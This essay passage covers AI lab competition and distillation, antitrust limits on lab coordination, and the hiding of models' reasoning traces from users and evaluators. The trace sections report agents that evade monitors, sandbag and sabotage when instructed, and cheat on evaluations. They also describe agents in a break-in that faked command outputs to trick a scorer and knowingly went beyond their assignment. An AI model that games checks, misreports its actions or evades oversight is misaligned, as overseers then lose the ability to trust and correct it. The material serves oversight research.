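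Anthropic has slowed down while complaining of being copied. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Six weeks is about two thirds of the 64 days by which Moonshot's latest model trailed at its release. Unless the delay had an ordinary cause, such as a shortage of chips, it shows that a lab with a short lead can still choose to give some of it up.

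Competition may still explain why the wait is so short. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic accepts voluntarily. The difference fits a lab that would wait longer if its rivals had to wait too. But it doesn't show which rivals Anthropic worries about, or whether copying has made them more threatening.

Amodei gives a broader defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), claiming that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices help a company recruit staff and competitors then adopt those practices. He thinks this works best when the company is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If he is right, a lab that rivals copy loses some of its influence over other labs' safety practices,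 as well as some of its time for testing.

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. Anthropic's safety argument against copying involves the same conflict of interest. Its paper on the US and China in 2028 urged democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company repeated its case for tighter export controls in July. A longer lead would benefit Anthropic whether it spent the time on testing or on selling Claude, so its support for these policies is poor evidence of what it would do with the time.

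### Coordination and antitrust law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information to counter distillation, and OpenAI reported the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum.

Antitrust law probably permits labs to warn each other about distillers. CNAS cites a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that companies may share information about cyber threats if the sharing is properly designed, because the information is technical and doesn't reveal things like prices. A 2015 law made this an exemption. But distillers abuse an ordinary commercial service instead of breaking into a network with malware, so the exemption may not cover warnings about them. A privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, also limits what providers may disclose about their customers. It lets providers disclose information to protect their own rights or property, but it is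 unclear how far this exception extends to sharing across the industry. The labs' lawyers therefore have to review these exchanges, which would be most useful if they were immediate.

An agreement to slow down carries more legal risk, because it could delay better products for customers. In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but did not think the labs had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

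Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite the July statement by senior employees as an early step toward that agreement. According to Huamani, they object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules.

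The lawsuit targets the kind of agreement that could let the labs stop racing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements for this purpose because no team in their model can safely become more cautious alone. Even a weak case may discourage labs from discussing an agreement. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, so the labs can't count on the federal government for a waiver either.

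American labs have more legal freedom to cooperate against copiers than to agree to slow down. Joint defences may lengthen their lead over Chinese followers, but nothing requires them to use the extra months for testing. If their closest rivals are other American labs, they may have no more time for testing than before.

### Telling copying apart from competition

How a lab restricts a model can help reveal its motive. A lab worried about cyberattacks would probably withhold the dangerous abilities from anyone it hasn't vetted, including people who use its chat app. A lab worried about copying would probably limit the API, hide the reasoning and refuse competitors even for harmless work, while still letting individuals use the app. The decision on Mythos looks more like a precaution against cyberattacks, and the decision on Cursor looks like one against copying.

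Testing times would be better evidence than release rules. Let $T$ be the number of days between the end of a model's training and its release. Researchers could compare how $T$ changes at a lab after it discovers a large distillation campaign with how it changes at a similar lab that rivals can't easily copy:

$$\text{effect of copying}=(T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}})_{\text{copied}}-(T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}})_{\text{not copied}}$$

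If safety testing fell from 60 days to 40 at a lab whose models were copied, and from 60 to 50 at a lab whose models were not, competition in general would account for 10 of the 20 days lost at the first lab and copying for the other 10. A lab of the second kind is hard to find because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported attempts to copy their models. Researchers could instead compare models within one lab, since distillers are more interested in copying coding and reasoning models than speech models, for example.

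Anthropic says its new safeguards have sharply cut the reasoning that distillers extract. If copying had been shortening Anthropic's tests, they should now get longer, unless pressure from OpenAI and Google keeps them short. November's chip rule also complicates the comparison between tests before and after the safeguards.

The most direct evidence would be internal records, such as a memo that might show that managers cut a test short after seeing a rival's model and believed the rival had trained on outputs from the managers' model. The antitrust lawsuit could uncover such memos if it reaches the exchange of documents. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has let in could also record, before each release, how long the lab had planned to test the model, how long it did, and the reason managers gave for any change.

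## What hidden reasoning costs users and outside overseers

An outside evaluator who wants to judge a model, and not only the lab's procedures, needs evidence of how the model reaches its answers. Reasoning traces are the easiest evidence of this to read, but the leading labs now hide them from almost everyone. Hiding them gives the labs some protection against rivals, but it also prevents customers from following the work they pay for and most researchers from checking the traces for signs of deception.

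### How traces became secret

OpenAI never showed users the raw traces of its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published with the model on 12 September 2024, gives several reasons. OpenAI hoped to monitor the traces for signs that a model was manipulating its user. It thought this could work only if it didn't train the traces to follow its policies or please readers, and it didn't want users to see the unaligned text that might result. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". OpenAI admitted that hiding the traces had disadvantages and tried to compensate by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the traces in its answers. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating to pay for tokens that the API never shows.

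Anthropic began with the opposite policy, making Claude's thought process visible "in raw form" in February 2025, partly so that people could understand and check its answers more easily. With Claude 4, released that May, it started to summarise long thought processes. The online guide *Claude 4* says that only about 5% were long enough to trigger a summary, and that developers could opt to see the full text. By June, Anthropic was telling customers who needed full traces from Claude 4 to contact its sales team.

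In 2025, Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries in AI Studio, its site for developers, having already removed them from its API. VentureBeat reported a fierce backlash from developers who had used the raw thoughts to find faults in their applications. According to TechIssuesToday, Google's Logan Kilpatrick conceded that the value of raw thoughts "is clear" and explained that summaries would help API customers see what the model was doing. That is a reason to add summaries to the API, but it doesn't explain why Google removed the full text from AI Studio. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a product manager said only that teams sometimes have to weigh many pros and cons.

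By late 2026, Anthropic's newest models left out even a summary of their reasoning unless the customer asked for one, and no display setting returned the raw trace, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Leaving out the summary makes answers start sooner, but customers pay for all the reasoning either way. Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse", without specifying which misuse. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching a session's logs for Claude's reasoning and finding 600 characters of encrypted text.

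Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2 Thinking can still read its full reasoning. This has affected which models researchers study. When OpenAI studied in December 2025 how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour from reasoning traces, it compared its own models with outside models that gave access to full traces: Kimi K2 Thinking, a small DeepSeek model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was by then ten months old.

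### What users lose

A trace can show a mistake that isn't visible in the answer. One Gemini user in *Massive Regression* often noticed from traces that the model had subtly misunderstood a request or failed to process a document. If a model reads only the first 30 pages of a 40-page contract, its summary may still look complete, and a customer who can't see the trace will find the gap only by reading the contract.

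The danger is greater with agents, because they act before anyone checks their work. O'Shei argues that a trace often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and that a user who sees it can sometimes stop the agent before it does something destructive.

A customer with an agent's full reasoning could have a second model read it, even when it runs to millions of tokens that few people would read themselves. Without that text, the customer depends on the lab's monitoring. OpenAI now runs such monitoring whenever customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. This may well catch serious misbehaviour, but OpenAI decides what counts as misbehaviour, and a general monitor may not check for problems specific to one customer, such as a purchasing agent that quietly favours one supplier.

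### Why a trace can reveal deception

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) sets out the safety argument for reading traces. Its authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. The paper gives two reasons to expect a trace to contain evidence of a harmful plan. A model may write down its plan out of habit, and it may be unable to do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning.

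The second reason comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, $L$. Information moves up through the layers and can get back to a lower one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom. After writing $n$ tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is therefore about

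$$(n+1)L$$

A model with 100 layers can take 100 steps in a row before it writes its first token, and about 600,000 by the end of a 6,000-token trace. To work out a plan that needs thousands of steps in a row, it has to write some intermediate results in the text.

A person might not be able to understand a model's written reasoning, since the model might give words its own meanings. So far models mostly use words as people do, because they learned to write from human text. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. They also warn that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning, and that new designs could let a model reason at length without writing its reasoning down.

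METR (2026) measured how much a monitor gains from seeing reasoning traces. METR gave AI agents an ordinary software task and a secret side task, such as installing a program with a known security flaw. Another model, the monitor, then read the record of each agent's work and rated how suspicious it was. METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs.

When GPT-5 completed its side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time from its actions and outputs alone, and 80% of the time when they also had its raw reasoning trace. The strongest monitor tended to fail when GPT-5 could do most of the side task in its reasoning and then only had to write a number or a few words to a file, which left almost nothing suspicious in the visible record.

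Access to reasoning helped monitors less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of Claude's traces, but monitors also caught Claude very often without seeing any reasoning, so there was less to gain. The experiment had only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and nobody had trained the agents to hide what they were doing.

A cleaner test would give one monitor the same runs three times, with the raw trace, with a summary and with neither. If $C$ is the catch rate, the share of the benefit that a summary preserves is

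$$\frac{C_{\text{summary}}-C_{\text{neither}}}{C_{\text{raw}}-C_{\text{neither}}}$$

If summaries of GPT-5's reasoning had raised the catch rate from 52% to 66%, they would have preserved half the benefit of the full reasoning. Any lab could run this test on its own models and publish the result to show customers what they lose by getting only a summary.

### How far to trust a trace

Even a full trace often omits things that influenced the model's answer, as Anthropic warned in 2025. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* replies that monitoring doesn't require a complete account. It treats the trace as a scratchpad for work the model can't do without writing it out. METR (2025) tested this by giving models clues to the answers. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that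 use. Omissions are therefore most common on easy tasks, which fits the argument from the transformer's design.

The newest evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, which it interprets as evidence that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall. OpenAI still concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their traces.

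Apollo Research, an outside AI safety group with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found a similar change. The model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed the tests less often, or noticed them without mentioning them.

### Reasons for secrecy other than competition

The best safety argument for hiding traces is the one OpenAI gave in 2024. If customers can read a trace, they will complain when it is rude, alarming or legally awkward, and the lab will be tempted to train the model to write more acceptable text. The model may then learn to leave bad intentions out of the trace without giving them up. Because of this danger, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation for or against showing traces to users. They add that if the people who rate a model's answers also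 see its reasoning, their preferences can affect later training even when the lab never scores the trace itself.

Labs do shape reasoning traces for readers. DeepSeek, for example, made R1's traces more readable than R1-Zero's. Nobody has shown that this made R1 better at concealing anything, but OpenAI wanted to avoid this kind of pressure.

The behavior of OpenAI's agents during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives the argument some support. The agents believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work, and they went to great lengths to falsify their actions in it, but they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests they may have learned this indifference because OpenAI tries not to train on traces, though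 METR isn't sure.

But a lab protects the trace by not training on it, and secrecy only makes that restraint easier. A lab could publish its traces without training on them, or it could train on traces it hides, and outsiders would have little chance of finding out. OpenAI has hidden its raw traces from users since o1, yet Astra's traces still became harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

A second argument for hiding reasoning is that traces can contain harmful material. Panfilov and colleagues found that hidden reasoning can include hazardous information even when the model refuses the request in its visible answer. This is a good reason to filter traces on dangerous subjects, but not to withhold reasoning about harmless ones, such as how to write a spreadsheet formula.

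Privacy is a weaker argument for hiding traces. A trace may contain passwords or personal details, but the customer who would read it has usually supplied them. Encrypting the trace also stops that customer from checking for those details before sharing a log.

### Who can read the originals

METR has had the widest access that any outside group has described, on terms that differed each time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw traces for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI had given it similar access to GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, published their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in after reading traces at OpenAI's offices.

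| Work | Reasoning that METR could read | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring experiment | GPT-5's raw traces, summaries of Claude's | Only OpenAI's models could monitor GPT-5's raw traces |
| Risk report on four companies | Raw traces from internal models | Companies could redact non-public information or leave without public notice, but couldn't veto the report |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Raw traces through the API | Confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's approval before publication |
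| Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts with raw traces | Six days on OpenAI's premises, at most 30 raw quotations, and redaction of non-public information |

METR says that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report didn't change its conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR says the same about its public report on GPT-5, from which METR removed some longer extracts of reasoning. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about Sol that depended on confidential information. In the report on four companies, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment, partly because it relies on good relations with the labs, which can refuse future evaluations.

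Even so, the access has affected what METR found. Reviewing GPT-5's reasoning helped METR rule out deliberate underperformance and exposed cheating. Finding cheating mattered more with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the length of software task that Sol completes half the time at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

In the Hugging Face case, the traces helped explain why about 700 agents took part in the attack during a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and hoped to trick it. Their actions alone might have suggested that they wanted the answers. Agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and joined in anyway.

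The traces could also be more accurate than the record of actions. At least 96 transcripts contained commands that agents had faked. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". In its reasoning, the agent noted with excitement that the trick had worked.

More complete records corrected at least one mistake. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts and thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a group project. On their third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, and they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

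The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Sol was one of the models that took part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. If other researchers had copies of the transcripts, they could repeat the analysis with a different company's model.

### Between secrecy and publication

A lab can tell the public something about its reasoning traces without releasing any. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI took these measurements for Astra and deserves credit for publishing the results, which were unfavourable. A rival learns almost nothing useful from such scores, but outsiders can't verify them without seeing some of the traces.

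Giving vetted evaluators access solves that problem but risks a leak. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged 5 million, the 1,300 transcripts held 6.5 billion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-R1's whole fine-tuning set. A leak of that size could be valuable to a rival, even though much of the text concerned cheating on one test, so keeping the data on the lab's premises is a reasonable precaution. A limit of 30 quotations is harder to justify, because a few hundred short extracts would teach a rival's model very little and would let readers judge the investigators' conclusions.

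A lab can require evaluators to work on secure premises without controlling their conclusions. Labs could agree to remove only technical secrets and let evaluators publish any finding about risk, with an independent party settling disputes. After the break-in, METR asked that investigators also be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. METR couldn't run the main model in its own investigation, as OpenAI had deactivated it.

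Selling full traces to approved customers is the easiest arrangement for a rival to exploit. McCanna reports that full output from Claude required an enterprise agreement. A rival could sign one through a front company, or buy the traces from a genuine customer. The lab could limit the damage by capping the traces each customer receives, but a thousand were enough for the s1 project to improve its student model's mathematics.

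Publishing old logs would help researchers more than users, who can't stop an agent with a trace published a year later. Competitors trail the leading labs by about two to eight months, so most would have matched the older model by the time its logs came out. They might still train on its traces, because a suitable older model can be a better teacher than a newer one, as the continued use of Alibaba's QwQ-32B shows. The lab would also have to remove customers' private data or publish only traces from its own tests.

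A lab could instead answer questions about a trace without showing it. A customer might ask whether the agent considered ignoring a spending limit, and a model at the lab would read the trace and reply yes or no. Each answer would give a rival at most one bit of information, so even if each token carried only one bit, reconstructing a 6,000-token trace would take at least 6,000 answers, which would be slow and easy to notice. But the customer would have to know what to ask and trust the lab's model to answer honestly.

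Keeping traces for a later audit gives a rival nothing unless someone breaks into the archive. It is also cheap, because at four bytes per token, a billion traces of 6,000 tokens take up 24 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. But many customers want the lab to delete their data, which is a harder problem.

Labs already send customers encrypted copies of the hidden reasoning, which could help with accident investigations. A customer whose agent had caused an accident could give the encrypted copy to an independent investigator, and the lab would decrypt it for that person alone. The lab wouldn't need to keep the customer's data, and the encryption would reveal any attempt to alter the record. For this to work, the lab would have to keep its old keys and accept a duty to use them even when the contents might embarrass it.
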